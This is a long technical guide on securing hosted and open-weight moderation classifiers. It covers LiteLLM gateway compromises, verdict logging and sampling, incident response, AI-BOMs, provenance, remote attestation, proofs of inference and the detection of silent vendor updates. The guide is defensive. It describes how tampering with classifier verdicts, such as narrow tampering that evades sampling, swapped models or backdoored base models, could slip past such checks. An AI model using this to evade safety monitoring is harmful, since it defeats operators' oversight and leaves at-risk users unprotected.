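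The machines that build the operator's software need similar limits, which are harder to set because builds download files from many places. An attacker can also send data out through a permitted service, such as a storage provider that the operator also uses. A firewall rule for outgoing traffic wouldn't have stopped someone from logging in through the XZ backdoor.

Finally, the application should keep its own log of verdicts on a machine that the gateway can't change. For each message, the log records the time, a random message number, the score received, the threshold and the action taken. The gateway's own records aren't enough, since an intruder may delete them. Markovic reports that the October attacker used one engineer's account to delete records of the release process.

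A log of received scores doesn't reveal by itself that the gateway changed them. To find out, the operator can send a random sample of messages directly to the vendor from another machine and compare the results. For the example service, with a million messages a day, suppose malicious code marks every harmful message as safe. A sample of 1,000 has about a 99% chance of including at least one that the vendor flags:

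1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.90)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

If the code passes only 50 chosen messages a day, the daily chance of detection falls to about 5%, even if the vendor would flag all 50. Sampling therefore detects crude tampering well but is poor at catching narrow tampering like this.

Logs should leave out passwords and keys. In March 2026 LiteLLM fixed a fault in which some custom safety checks copied whole requests into the logs, including the keys sent with them. Anyone with access to those logs could have read the keys.

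### The first day after a compromise

When an operator learns that its gateway ran a malicious release, the order of its response steps matters, because replacing keys on an infected machine may expose the new keys to the attacker.

1. Find every machine that installed or ran the release, including build systems and developers' laptops. Use the longest exposure period that any reliable source gives.
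2. Disconnect those machines, but keep a copy of their disks and logs for investigators. Send messages to the classifier from a clean machine, or follow the plan for an outage.
3. Cancel and replace every key and password the machines could reach, working from a clean computer. Start with cloud and administrator accounts, then the keys stored in the gateway. Try each old key afterwards to confirm that it no longer works.
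4. Rebuild the gateway from a version released before the attack, on a new machine if possible.
5. Look for signs that the attacker used the stolen access, such as new accounts, unusual AI bills, or changes to thresholds and safety settings.
6. Recheck the messages that passed through the gateway during the exposure.
7. Tell the people responsible for privacy and legal notices as soon as exposure looks likely, since any deadline for telling regulators may already be running.

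Security advice after both attacks supports a broad response. In March, an advisory on the Openwall mailing list (2026) told users to assume that any credentials available to LiteLLM might have leaked, and to look for unexpected changes and network traffic. The monitoring company Datadog likewise advised against checking only whether the bad package was still installed, since removing it leaves behind anything else the attacker added.

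Reinstalling the gateway on the same machine could also start malware that loads whenever Python does, because Python's usual installer is itself a Python program. The Korean-language summary *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) told users to delete the malicious files before installing version 1.106.2. Installing the gateway on a new machine avoids this risk.

An operator also shouldn't rely on the first explanation of an attack when choosing which keys to replace. On 21 October LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had entered through a recently patched flaw. Two days later it traced the entry to the key it had leaked in May. An operator that replaced only the keys connected with the suspected flaw could have missed others that the malware had copied.

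The malicious LiteLLM release came out at 4:40 a.m. in California, so operators need at least two people who can cancel keys at any hour and who know where the list of keys is. A small operator can write that list in an afternoon, but compiling it during an attack is much harder.

### Rechecking the messages

The exposure lasts from when the malicious code first runs on the operator's machines until a clean gateway takes over, which can be much longer than the package was available for download. If the example service ran the October release for eight hours, about 333,000 messages passed through it, of which about 1,667 were harmful. The operator resends the stored messages to the classifier through the clean gateway, with the same threshold, and compares the new verdicts with the old ones.

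If nobody tampered with the verdicts, the two sets should be almost identical. If the malicious gateway passed everything, the second check would flag about 1,500 harmful messages and 3,317 harmless ones. At ten seconds each, reviewers would need more than 13 hours to read all 4,817, so they should begin with self-harm and threats, where someone may still be in danger. At the rates used earlier, about 67 of the harmful messages would concern self-harm. The operator should also compare blocked messages, because an attacker could have silenced harmless users.

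When the compromise is at the vendor, rechecking messages with the same service proves little until the vendor has fixed the problem. The operator can recheck them with an open-weight classifier instead and ask the vendor exactly when the exposure began and ended. The two classifiers will disagree on many messages even without tampering, so the operator can run the same comparison on a week of messages from before the attack to judge whether the number of disagreements is unusual.

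None of this is possible if the operator has deleted the messages. Keeping them conflicts with the privacy advice to store as little as possible, but a reasonable compromise is to keep encrypted copies for about a week on a machine that the gateway can't read. A week would have covered both LiteLLM attacks for an operator that responded promptly, but very little of an attack as long as SolarWinds.

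## Checking what the vendor runs: SBOMs, signatures and attestation

After a break-in, a vendor usually tells its customers that it has removed the malicious code and restored the right model. Customers can't inspect its servers to confirm this, so they depend on evidence the vendor supplies. An SBOM or AI-BOM lists what the vendor says its system contains. A signature or provenance record shows who released a file and how they built it. In a supplier attestation, the vendor promises that it follows certain security practices. In remote attestation, hardware in the server reports which code the server has loaded.

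### The declared ingredients

SBOMs come in two widely adopted formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). Programs can read both, so an operator can search hundreds of SBOMs for one component in seconds.

Both formats now have fields for models and datasets. Here is a shortened CycloneDX entry for an invented classifier:

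```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "example-harm-classifier",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supplier": { "name": "Example Moderation Ltd" },
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e41b" }
  ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "example-base-4b", "version": "1.0" }
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
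      "datasets": [
        { "type": "dataset", "name": "labelled-chat-2026-03" }
      ]
    },
    "quantitativeAnalysis": {
      "performanceMetrics": [
        { "type": "recall", "value": "0.90",
          "slice": "self-harm, English" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The entry lists the model's version, the hash of its weights and the training dataset, and names the base model under "ancestors". It also gives a recall of 90% on English messages about self-harm. SPDX 3 can hold the same facts, but links a model to its data through relationships called "trainedOn" and "testedOn".

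Every field is a claim by whoever wrote the entry. The recall figure is hard to use because the entry doesn't give the threshold. A classifier might reach 90% recall at a threshold of 0.2 but much less at 0.5, the threshold the operator uses for blocking. SPDX 3 has a field for the threshold, "metricDecisionThreshold", and a vendor that uses CycloneDX can add it as a custom property.

The base model's name is more useful. If an operator's two classifiers were built on the same base model, they probably share some mistakes. If someone later finds a backdoor in that base model, the operator knows at once which of its classifiers to check.

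Customers learn little from a training dataset's name alone, but a moderation vendor can hardly publish the users' messages it trained on. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX with a field for the source datasets and the conditions of access to them. A vendor could use a similar field to describe private data without releasing it.

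Tools for writing AI-BOMs are still immature. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that few tools can automatically produce a standard SPDX 3 AI-BOM. *AIBoMGen* (2026) adds that the competing formats can confuse developers and don't always work together. Even within CycloneDX, people put the same fact in different places. The sample above lists the training data inside the model's entry, while a proposal for an AI-BOM checker, GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, makes each training dataset a separate component. A program that checks only one place could report the data as missing.

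Automatic tools also tend to copy what the model's maker has already published. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used OWASP's generator, which takes the name of a model on Hugging Face and fills in the AI-BOM from the public model card, licence and configuration files. The study then checked that each result was valid JSON with the expected fields. This check can find a badly formed AI-BOM but can't detect false information in a well-formed one.

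### What the guidance on SBOMs asks for

CISA's 2026 list of minimum elements for an SBOM has 17 data fields, ten of them new since 2021. The new ones include each component's hash and a signature by the SBOM's author. The signature shows who wrote the SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is accurate or complete. CISA suggests looking for missing components with tools that analyse the finished program.

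CISA now expects SBOMs to cover indirect dependencies, meaning the components of components. The 2021 version of the guidance required only top-level components. A top-level list could omit a package like LiteLLM, which is often an indirect dependency.

CISA also allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code. A vendor could argue that a model's weights are data and omit them, so an operator should ask explicitly for the model to be listed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA's 2023 position that SBOMs should include AI models and their data, but the 2026 list has no fields specific to either.

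The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list for AI fills much of that gap. One of its seven groups of fields is for models, and covers the base model and any known weaknesses. Another is for datasets, and covers where the data came from, who labelled it and how sensitive it is.

The performance group in the G7 list covers robustness against manipulation, uptime, response time and similar measures, but not recall or false positives. A vendor could therefore fill in the whole list without disclosing that its classifier misses half of all threats, though it could choose to report this as a known weakness. This omission is understandable in a document by cyber security agencies, but an operator has to ask for accuracy figures separately.

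Both documents are voluntary.

### Following a model from training to deployment

A digital signature on a file shows that the holder of a particular key approved that exact file. A provenance record describes how and where the file was produced, and from what. in-toto, an open-source project that began at New York University, defines a standard format for these records. Each record contains the hash of a file and a statement about that file, and whoever makes the statement signs both together.

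Here is how a careful vendor might use these records for the invented classifier:

1. **Inputs.** The vendor hashes the labelled messages and the base model, after checking the signature of the base model's maker.
2. **Training.** The platform that runs the training job signs a record of the code, data and base model that went in and the hash of the weights that came out.
3. **Evaluation.** A separate job tests the weights and signs the scores together with the weights' hash, so that nobody can later attach the scores to another model.
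4. **Compression.** The vendor stores the weights at lower precision so that the classifier runs faster. The result is a new file with a new hash and perhaps slightly different scores, so the vendor needs a record linking the two files and should repeat the evaluation.
5. **Release.** The vendor signs the finished model. A tool that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in 2025 hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list.
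6. **Deployment.** Before loading the model, the server checks the signature and the earlier records, and refuses to continue if a hash doesn't match.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. If the vendor evaluates the original weights but runs compressed ones, it measured its published recall on a model that no customer uses.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can trust the kind of record made in step 2. The levels for builds are:

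| Level | What the producer does | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Supplies a provenance record | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong build |
| 2 | Uses a hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Someone altering the file after the build |
| 3 | Uses a service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | A malicious build step forging the record |

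These levels are easier to apply to ordinary software than to models. An outsider can rebuild some programs from their source code and get an identical file. Two training runs usually produce slightly different weights even with the same code and data, so the outsider has to trust the training platform's record. *AIBoMGen* notes that most mainstream platforms favour ease of use over verification, so outsiders cannot confirm claims about how a vendor trained its model.

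If LiteLLM had published provenance for every release and customers had required it, their installers would have rejected the packages in the March attack, which didn't come from the official build system. The malicious October release did come from that system, so its provenance record would have been genuine, like the signatures on the SolarWinds updates. The record could still have helped investigators identify the exact source code behind the release.

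An operator that runs an open-weight classifier can carry out step 6 itself. A hosted classifier's weights stay on the vendor's servers, so customers can check only the records for software they install, such as the client library.

### Promises about practice

A supplier attestation covers how a company works rather than any particular file. The best-known example is a form the US government introduced in March 2024 for companies that sell it software. Companies declared, among other things, that they protected the systems they used to build their software and checked their code for known flaws.

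The attestation requirement came from a presidential order of May 2021 and two later memoranda. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that the requirement applied to the producer of the finished software. If the producer couldn't provide the attestation, the agency had to ask for an extension to keep using the product.

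The government withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the earlier rules "unproven and burdensome" and left each federal agency to set its own. Vought sets such policies as director of the Office of Management and Budget. Agencies can still use the form and must still keep an inventory of their software.

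Lipner, who directs the software security industry group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden. *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* argues that any company with a mature security programme would meet the requirements anyway. SAFECode's main complaint was that the attestation form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework for secure development. If Lipner is right, the form did little to distinguish good suppliers from average ones, although it could still have exposed companies with no security programme.

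The vendor of a hosted classifier could truthfully attest to following every practice on the form and still replace its model without telling anyone, because none of the practices concerns changes in the software's answers.

In the January memorandum, Vought tells agencies that request an SBOM in a contract for a cloud platform to specify the "runtime production environment", which means the software actually running on the vendor's servers. Private operators could do the same, because an SBOM for an earlier test version would be much less useful.

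### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation can replace part of the trust in the vendor with trust in the chip's maker. It depends on confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the server's administrator can't read it. Recent Intel and AMD server processors support this, as do Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the H100 onwards.

Suppose a user writes "I started hurting myself again", and the operator wants to be sure that only a particular classifier can read the message. The exchange goes like this:

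1. The operator's software sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The server's processor has already hashed the code that it loaded into the protected memory. This hash is the measurement. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and a public key that the protected program has created, using a secret key tied to the chip.
3. The operator's software checks that the signature leads back to the chip's maker, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the chip's own internal software has no known serious flaw.
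4. It compares the measurement with a value that the vendor has published.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the message with the public key from the report and sends it.

The random number stops the server from replaying a report that it recorded before someone changed the code. Including the public key prevents the server from showing a genuine report from one machine and passing the message to another. The operator's software encrypts the message only after these checks, so a failed check doesn't expose it.

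Companies along the route, such as Cloudflare in OpenAI's case, could then carry the message without reading it. But if the operator's gateway performs the check for the application, the text is still exposed to the gateway and to any malicious code running there.

The measurement also has to cover the model's weights. If the protected program starts and then downloads the "latest" weights, the measurement will be the same whichever model it runs. The vendor can prevent this by building the weights' hash into the measured code, so that the program refuses to load any other weights. The vendor should do the same for any default threshold or list of categories.

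If the measurement includes the weights, any change the vendor makes to the model also changes the measurement, so the operator would learn of an update at the next connection. Every security fix to the surrounding software would change the measurement too. To avoid an alarm each time, the vendor can report the model's hash as a separate value.

An operator can use a published measurement to confirm only that the server is running the same code as before. To find out what that code does, someone outside the vendor has to inspect the source, build it and get the same measurement. The vendor should also record the published values in a public log that it can't edit afterwards. Otherwise it could show one customer a different value from everyone else.

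### Systems in use, and what they cost

Apple has run a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 to handle AI requests that are too large for a phone. Apple publishes its server software in a public log, and the phone encrypts each request only to servers whose measurements appear there. In 2025 Meta introduced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems sell attested access to open-weight language models.

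None of the large moderation services seems to offer customers the same check. An operator that wants an attested classifier would probably have to run an open-weight one on rented confidential-computing hardware, or find a hosting company to do so.

Protection slows models modestly. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models with and without it. On H100 GPUs, protection reduced the number of words processed per second by 4–8%, and the loss shrank as inputs and batches grew. On processors without a GPU, the loss was under 10% and delays were up to 20% longer. The slowdown for moderation might be near the top of these ranges because most messages are short.

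For the example service, an 8% loss on the two GPUs that run Qwen3Guard would cost about $270 a month. Engineering time would probably cost more, because somebody has to maintain the checking software, follow the chipmakers' security notices and approve new measurements. If that person is away when the vendor releases an urgent fix, the application will either stop sending messages or, worse, skip the check.

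### Where the hardware is weak

Researchers regularly find flaws in confidential computing. Chipmakers can fix many of them with updates, so the operator's software has to check the chip's version as well as its signature.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025 several research teams defeated protections from Intel and AMD by placing a small device between a server's processor and its memory. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, extracted keys that processors use to sign their attestation reports, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key could produce a convincing report for a machine that has no protection.

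These attacks require physical access to the server, and the chipmakers don't promise protection against someone who has it. Remote criminals usually don't, but the vendor or its cloud host does, and confidential computing is supposed to keep both of them out. An operator can reduce this risk by choosing a vendor that rents its machines from a large cloud company instead of housing them itself. The vendor's staff then can't reach the hardware, and the cloud company has little reason to attack its customers.

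Attestation also can't show whether the measured code is any good. If the classifier contains a hidden backdoor from its training, the hardware will still correctly report the hash of the backdoored model.

### Proving an answer with mathematics

A cryptographic proof of inference works without trusted hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then compute a proof that those weights produce a particular answer from a particular message. Anyone can check the proof in far less time than the vendor took to make it.

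Generating the proof is the slow part. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (2025) reports less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with about a fifth as many parameters as the smallest Qwen3Guard. At 25 seconds each, proving all of the example service's million daily messages would keep about 290 machines busy around the clock. Newer methods may be faster, but they would need to be orders of magnitude faster to cover ordinary moderation traffic.

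Proving a random sample is more realistic. Suppose the vendor secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of messages. If the operator picks 100 answers a day and demands proofs, the chance that at least one comes from the cheaper model is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

At 25 seconds per proof, a sample of 100 messages would take one machine about 42 minutes. The operator must choose the sample after the vendor has answered, because a vendor that knew the sample in advance could use the right model for only those messages.

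*TOPLOC* (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, describes a cheaper method for open-weight models. The host returns a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, and the customer checks it by running the same input on its own copy of the model. An operator that pays another company to host gpt-oss-safeguard could use this to check whether the host has swapped in a smaller model. The method doesn't work for a vendor's secret model, because the customer has no copy.

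### A correct record of a worse classifier

All of this evidence can be accurate while the classifier gets worse. Suppose the vendor of the invented classifier replaces version 2.1.0 with 2.2.0. It signs the new model, updates the AI-BOM and publishes the new measurement, but recall on self-harm falls from 90% to 60%. An auditor who read only the records would find them all correct and miss the drop in recall.

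A customer of an ordinary hosted service can check even less, because they have no model file to compare with the hash in the AI-BOM. Without remote attestation or a proof of inference, they cannot tell whether the model that hash identifies is the one answering their requests.

Researchers have started to connect these records to performance. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs a safety benchmark inside confidential hardware, so a vendor can be tested without showing the auditor its weights or seeing the test. For moderation, this would let an auditor reuse a secret collection of harmful messages without worrying that vendors will train on it. The result would still apply only to messages like those in the test.

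A hosted classifier's SBOM has practical value because, as CISA points out, an organisation with SBOMs can respond much faster to a newly discovered flaw.

CISA gives no measurements, but the first LiteLLM attack illustrates how SBOMs would help. An operator with an SBOM for each of its applications could have searched those SBOMs for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 within minutes of the announcement, instead of having to inspect its machines one by one.

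A vendor's SBOM can help in the same way. If it lists one of the malicious versions, the operator can start replacing keys and rechecking messages before the vendor finishes its investigation. The SBOM has to be recent, because those packages were available only for hours and a list from the previous week would have shown an older, harmless version.

Written records also make it easier to hold a vendor to account for a false statement. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle US government claims that it had misrepresented the cyber security of its products. A private customer would have to rely on other laws, but a signed statement that version 2.1.0 handled every request in May would give that customer a much stronger case than a web page promising "industry-leading safety".

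### Whether EU law reaches a hosted classifier

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will make SBOMs compulsory for many products from 11 December 2027. Each SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies. CISA now recommends more than this, and a manufacturer could comply without listing an indirect dependency like LiteLLM. Manufacturers don't have to give the SBOM to their customers. They have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting since 11 September 2026.

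The Act covers products, including software that a customer installs, but generally not services. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's final guidance of July 2026, explains that the Act usually doesn't cover software that users access remotely. The main exception is remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the product's manufacturer designed the remote software or commissioned it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of a web application used only through a browser, which doesn't count as a product unless it supports a product.

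Applied to safety classifiers, the rules probably work out like this:

| Arrangement | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A chat website calls a hosted classifier | Generally not, to either the website or the classifier |
| A phone app relies on a classifier service that the app's maker built | Yes, to the app and the service together |
| A phone app relies on another company's hosted classifier | Yes to the app, whose maker must assess the risk from the classifier |
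| An operator buys and installs a gateway | Yes, to the gateway |

The third row is based on the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, which treats a ready-made online service much like a component from another company. The app's maker should check the service's security, and the draft encourages the maker to ensure that the provider reports changes. The Act doesn't require the classifier's vendor to report them, so the app's maker has to get that commitment in a contract.

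According to Orrick, a company that offers both a free open-source version of its software and a paid one has only the lighter duties of an open-source "steward" for the free version. The Act may therefore not guarantee an SBOM to an operator that uses the free version of a gateway.

Cloud services fall under a different EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, which requires medium-sized and larger providers to manage their security risks. A small moderation start-up may be outside both laws.

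### What to request

Most operators will therefore have to ask for this evidence themselves, and a large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a small customer. The evaluation results and the AI-BOM are the best items to request first, because a competent vendor already needs that information for its own work.

| Request | A useful answer | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Recall and false positive rate by category and language, with the threshold, a description of the test and the model's version | Test the classifier on labelled messages from the application |
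| An AI-BOM, updated with each new model | Version, base model, datasets and hash, with "unknown" and "withheld" marked separately | Ask at least for the base model, and record the gaps in the inventory |
| An SBOM of the runtime production environment | A signed list, no more than a few days old, that includes indirect dependencies | Ask for a promise to say within 24 hours whether the service uses a named component |
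| Signed provenance for the client library | SLSA build level 2 or 3, with instructions for checking it | Pin the library to a hash and wait a week before ordinary updates |
| A statement of security practices | The product, the practices and the date, signed by a named officer | Ask for an independent certificate, such as ISO 27001 |
| Remote attestation | Published measurements that cover the weights, and checking software that outsiders can inspect | Send less text, or run an open-weight classifier for the most sensitive messages |

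## Detecting changes the vendor does not announce

Even if a vendor refuses all these requests, the operator can send it the same messages each day and check whether the answers change. This can reveal unannounced updates, as well as faults the vendor hasn't noticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that server faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to one of its language models and went undetected for weeks.

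### How far Perspective's scores moved

Perspective's silent updates are the best measured. RealToxicityPrompts is a public collection of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation and scored with Perspective before September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). At a threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts labeled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts lost the label and 232 gained it.

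The scores of whole sentences moved even more. The makers had picked about 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale:

| Perspective score | Sentences, original scores | Sentences, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

A forum that automatically deleted everything scoring above 0.75 would have deleted only about a fifth as many of these sentences in 2023, even though its own settings had not changed.

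Many of the changes look like corrections. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, presumably because the club's name had raised the older model's score. "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Some prompts containing obscene insults rose sharply, one from 0.11 to 0.89. These are among the most extreme cases, so they may not be typical of all 10,000. But they show that a large change isn't necessarily bad, and that someone has to read the messages to find out.

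The rescoring also changed the results of HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models. HELM used Perspective to measure how often each model produced toxic text, and scored each model when adding it to the benchmark. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of all 37 models in April 2023, 13 models got a different result on this measure and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. HELM was about six months old at the time, so at least some of the change in scores had happened within those months.

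Jigsaw ran a mailing group for announcements but said it couldn't notify users of every update. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the largest recent changes. In 2026, Hartmann and colleagues accepted that new slurs and coded language gave Jigsaw good reason to retrain the model. They objected that it did so "without version pinning or changelogs", which left users unable to request the old model or find out when the new one was introduced.

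Perspective may not be unusual. A 2022 study cited by Chauvin and colleagues found significant shifts in a third of the other machine learning services it tested.

### What the large vendors do now

OpenAI upgrades its moderation model continuously, but customers can avoid the upgrades by requesting a pinned version. According to OpenAI's reference page for the model, *omni-moderation*, dated versions keep "performance and behavior" consistent. The page lists only one, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and "omni-moderation-latest" currently points to it, so an operator can switch to the dated name today without changing any verdicts. The example code in OpenAI's guide uses "latest", so a developer who copied it will receive the next upgrade automatically.

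Until September 2024, OpenAI's client library said that OpenAI would update one moderation model, "text-moderation-stable", only after advance notice, and would upgrade a "latest" model automatically. It warned that the stable model might be slightly less accurate. OpenAI's *feat(api): add omni-moderation model* (2024), a change to the library, kept the stable model on the list but removed that description. It referred developers instead to the online guide, which now doesn't mention advance notice.

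The upgrade that month shows how different two versions can be. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports a 42% improvement across 40 languages, with a 6.4-fold improvement in Telugu. It also reports gains in 98% of the languages, so one of the 40 probably didn't improve. OpenAI expects scores to be "significantly more consistent" across future models, which would let operators keep their thresholds, but nobody can check this until the next model is released.

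Outside evidence suggests that the endpoint has been stable between announced updates. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent it 3,121 Wikipedia pages every week during the summer of 2025 and saw no change in its overall behaviour. This suggests that, at least during that summer, not every vendor was silently changing its classifier.

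Amazon's practice is harder to classify. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records that on 19 November 2025 the company upgraded several filters in the Standard tier of Guardrails to handle computer code better, "without requiring changes to existing configurations". Amazon announced this upgrade, but an operator that didn't follow the page could have seen different verdicts from a configuration it hadn't changed.

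Guardrails lets operators save a configuration as a numbered version, but this may freeze only the operator's own settings, such as its forbidden topics, while the model underneath changes. Operators should ask AWS in writing which parts a numbered version freezes, then test an old version before and after the next upgrade.

Two customer reports on a Microsoft support forum concern the company's filter in Azure OpenAI. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, describes a prompt containing an incident report with descriptions of injuries, which the filter flagged for self-harm about 60% of the time in July 2025. A few weeks later the prompt passed consistently, though Donoher had changed neither the prompt nor the settings. A volunteer moderator, who doesn't speak for Microsoft, replied that the company sometimes updates the filter without announcing it and publishes no changelog.

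The other report is weaker. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, a developer at LG Electronics (2026) complained that the filter had started to rate harmless requests, such as one for news about Yemen, as low severity instead of high, and no longer blocked them. Microsoft's support staff closed the case in February after reviewing the filter settings with the customer. They didn't confirm any change to the model, so the cause may have been a setting.

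Both reports are weak evidence of a silent update, because each covers only a prompt or two and neither customer had a record of repeated tests. Donoher's is more convincing, but it doesn't give the number of passes. At a 60% flag rate, five passes in a row would happen by chance only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

### The argument for updating quietly

Vendors have good reasons to update quickly. A new slur can spread within days, and if a vendor had to give a month's notice before blocking it, users would keep seeing it during that month. Vendors can also argue that a detailed changelog helps attackers, because people who read that the classifier now catches a certain misspelling will switch to another. Old versions also cost money to run and keep their known weaknesses.

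A useful notice could give the date, the categories affected, and whether the vendor expects more flags or fewer, without listing newly blocked phrases. For urgent fixes, the vendor could upgrade the "latest" version at once, tell customers the same day, and keep the old model available under its dated name for perhaps 90 days. Operators worried about new abuse would get the fix immediately, while those that need stable thresholds would have time to test. OpenAI's old pair of models worked roughly this way.

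Secrecy probably doesn't delay attackers for long either, since anyone can send phrases to a free endpoint and see which ones it flags. The cost of running old versions is a more serious objection and a fair reason to keep the overlap short.

Updating a classifier quickly also carries risks. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of research on moderation, notes that models can lose old abilities when developers retrain them for new policies and threats. A classifier retrained on new slang may become worse at recognising threats, so the review recommends continuous monitoring by category.

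### Building the reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of test messages that the operator repeatedly sends to the classifier. It should be private. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, has been public for years, so a vendor could have trained on it, and a classifier might keep doing well on those prompts while getting worse on other messages.

The best test material is real messages from the application, stripped of personal details and labeled by human reviewers. The operator should include harmful messages that the classifier missed as well as ones it caught. Otherwise, the operator won't notice when an update improves recall. The test set also needs harmless messages, especially ones that use alarming words innocently, such as "What is suicide?" OpenAI tells customers never to submit known child sexual abuse material, so operators can't test that kind of detection with real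 examples.

The size depends on how small a change the operator wants to see. If an update reverses the verdict on 1% of messages of some kind, the chance that at least one of 300 such messages changes is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Each combination of category and language needs its own test messages, because an update can improve detection of English hate speech while worsening detection of Polish self-harm content. At 300 harmful messages per combination, an operator with five categories and three languages would need 4,500, plus perhaps 300 harmless ones in each language, for a total of 5,400. That's a lot of labelling for a small team, which could begin with self-harm and threats in its main language and add the rest over several months.

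Operators can make the test more sensitive by adding messages that score close to the threshold. Chauvin and colleagues show mathematically that, for language models, the most sensitive prompts are those with two almost tied answers, because even a tiny change to the model can change which answer it gives. A message that scores 0.49 against a threshold of 0.5 should work similarly. These borderline messages belong in a separate group because they exaggerate the effect of every update. If 30% of them change, that doesn't mean recall has fallen by 30%.

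Running the test costs very little. If messages average 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 1,000 messages contain 50,000 tokens. OpenAI's free tier allows 10,000 tokens a minute and 5,000 requests a day, so the test would take about five minutes and use a fifth of the day's requests. At Microsoft's 2024 price, running it daily would cost about $150 a year.

### Measuring the noise first

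Some verdicts change from one run to the next even when the vendor has changed nothing. A language model's results can vary slightly depending on which other requests the server is handling, so a message near the threshold may be flagged in one run and not in another.

Dai and colleagues found that OpenAI's endpoint gave inconsistent verdicts over time on 92 of their 3,121 pages (2.95%), more than the roughly 75 pages it flagged in an average run. The count may therefore include differences between the current model and its predecessor, whose results they also recorded, and the current model's own verdicts could vary much less.

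They also repeated some prompts 100 times on GPT-4.1, a language model they monitored alongside the endpoint. It always refused to repeat a page on the history of abortion, never refused one about skilled workers, and refused one on anti-abortion movements 75 times. They could not have estimated the refusal rate for that last page from a single run.

The operator should start by sending the whole test set about ten times over a couple of days, at different hours, and counting how many verdicts differ between pairs of runs. It should store the scores as well as the flags. If a threatening message's score falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the message is still flagged and the number of flags doesn't change, but another drop of the same size would let it through.

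Each run should also record the threshold, the model name and the other settings, which might have settled the LG case in minutes. The test messages should take the same route as live traffic, including the gateway. If verdicts change, the operator can resend the messages directly to the vendor to see whether the gateway is the cause. If the gateway caches answers, caching should be turned off for the test, because otherwise the operator will keep receiving old verdicts.

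### Deciding whether a difference is real

Suppose the operator sends 1,000 reference messages today and compares the verdicts with a run from last month:

| | Flagged today | Not flagged today |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged last month | 480 | 30 |
| Not flagged last month | 10 | 480 |

The total number of flags has fallen only from 510 to 490, which looks unimportant. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of yes-or-no results on the same items, ignores the 960 messages whose verdicts stayed the same. If the differences were only noise, a message would be as likely to gain a flag as to lose one, so the 40 changes should split roughly evenly, like 40 coin tosses. The test measures how uneven the split is:

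(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

Noise would produce a value of 10 or more only about 0.2% of the time, so the operator can be fairly confident that the classifier has become less strict on this kind of message. Perspective's change would have removed the label from about 100 of a random 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts and added it to two, giving a value of about 94. An operator could therefore have easily detected that change with a modest reference set.

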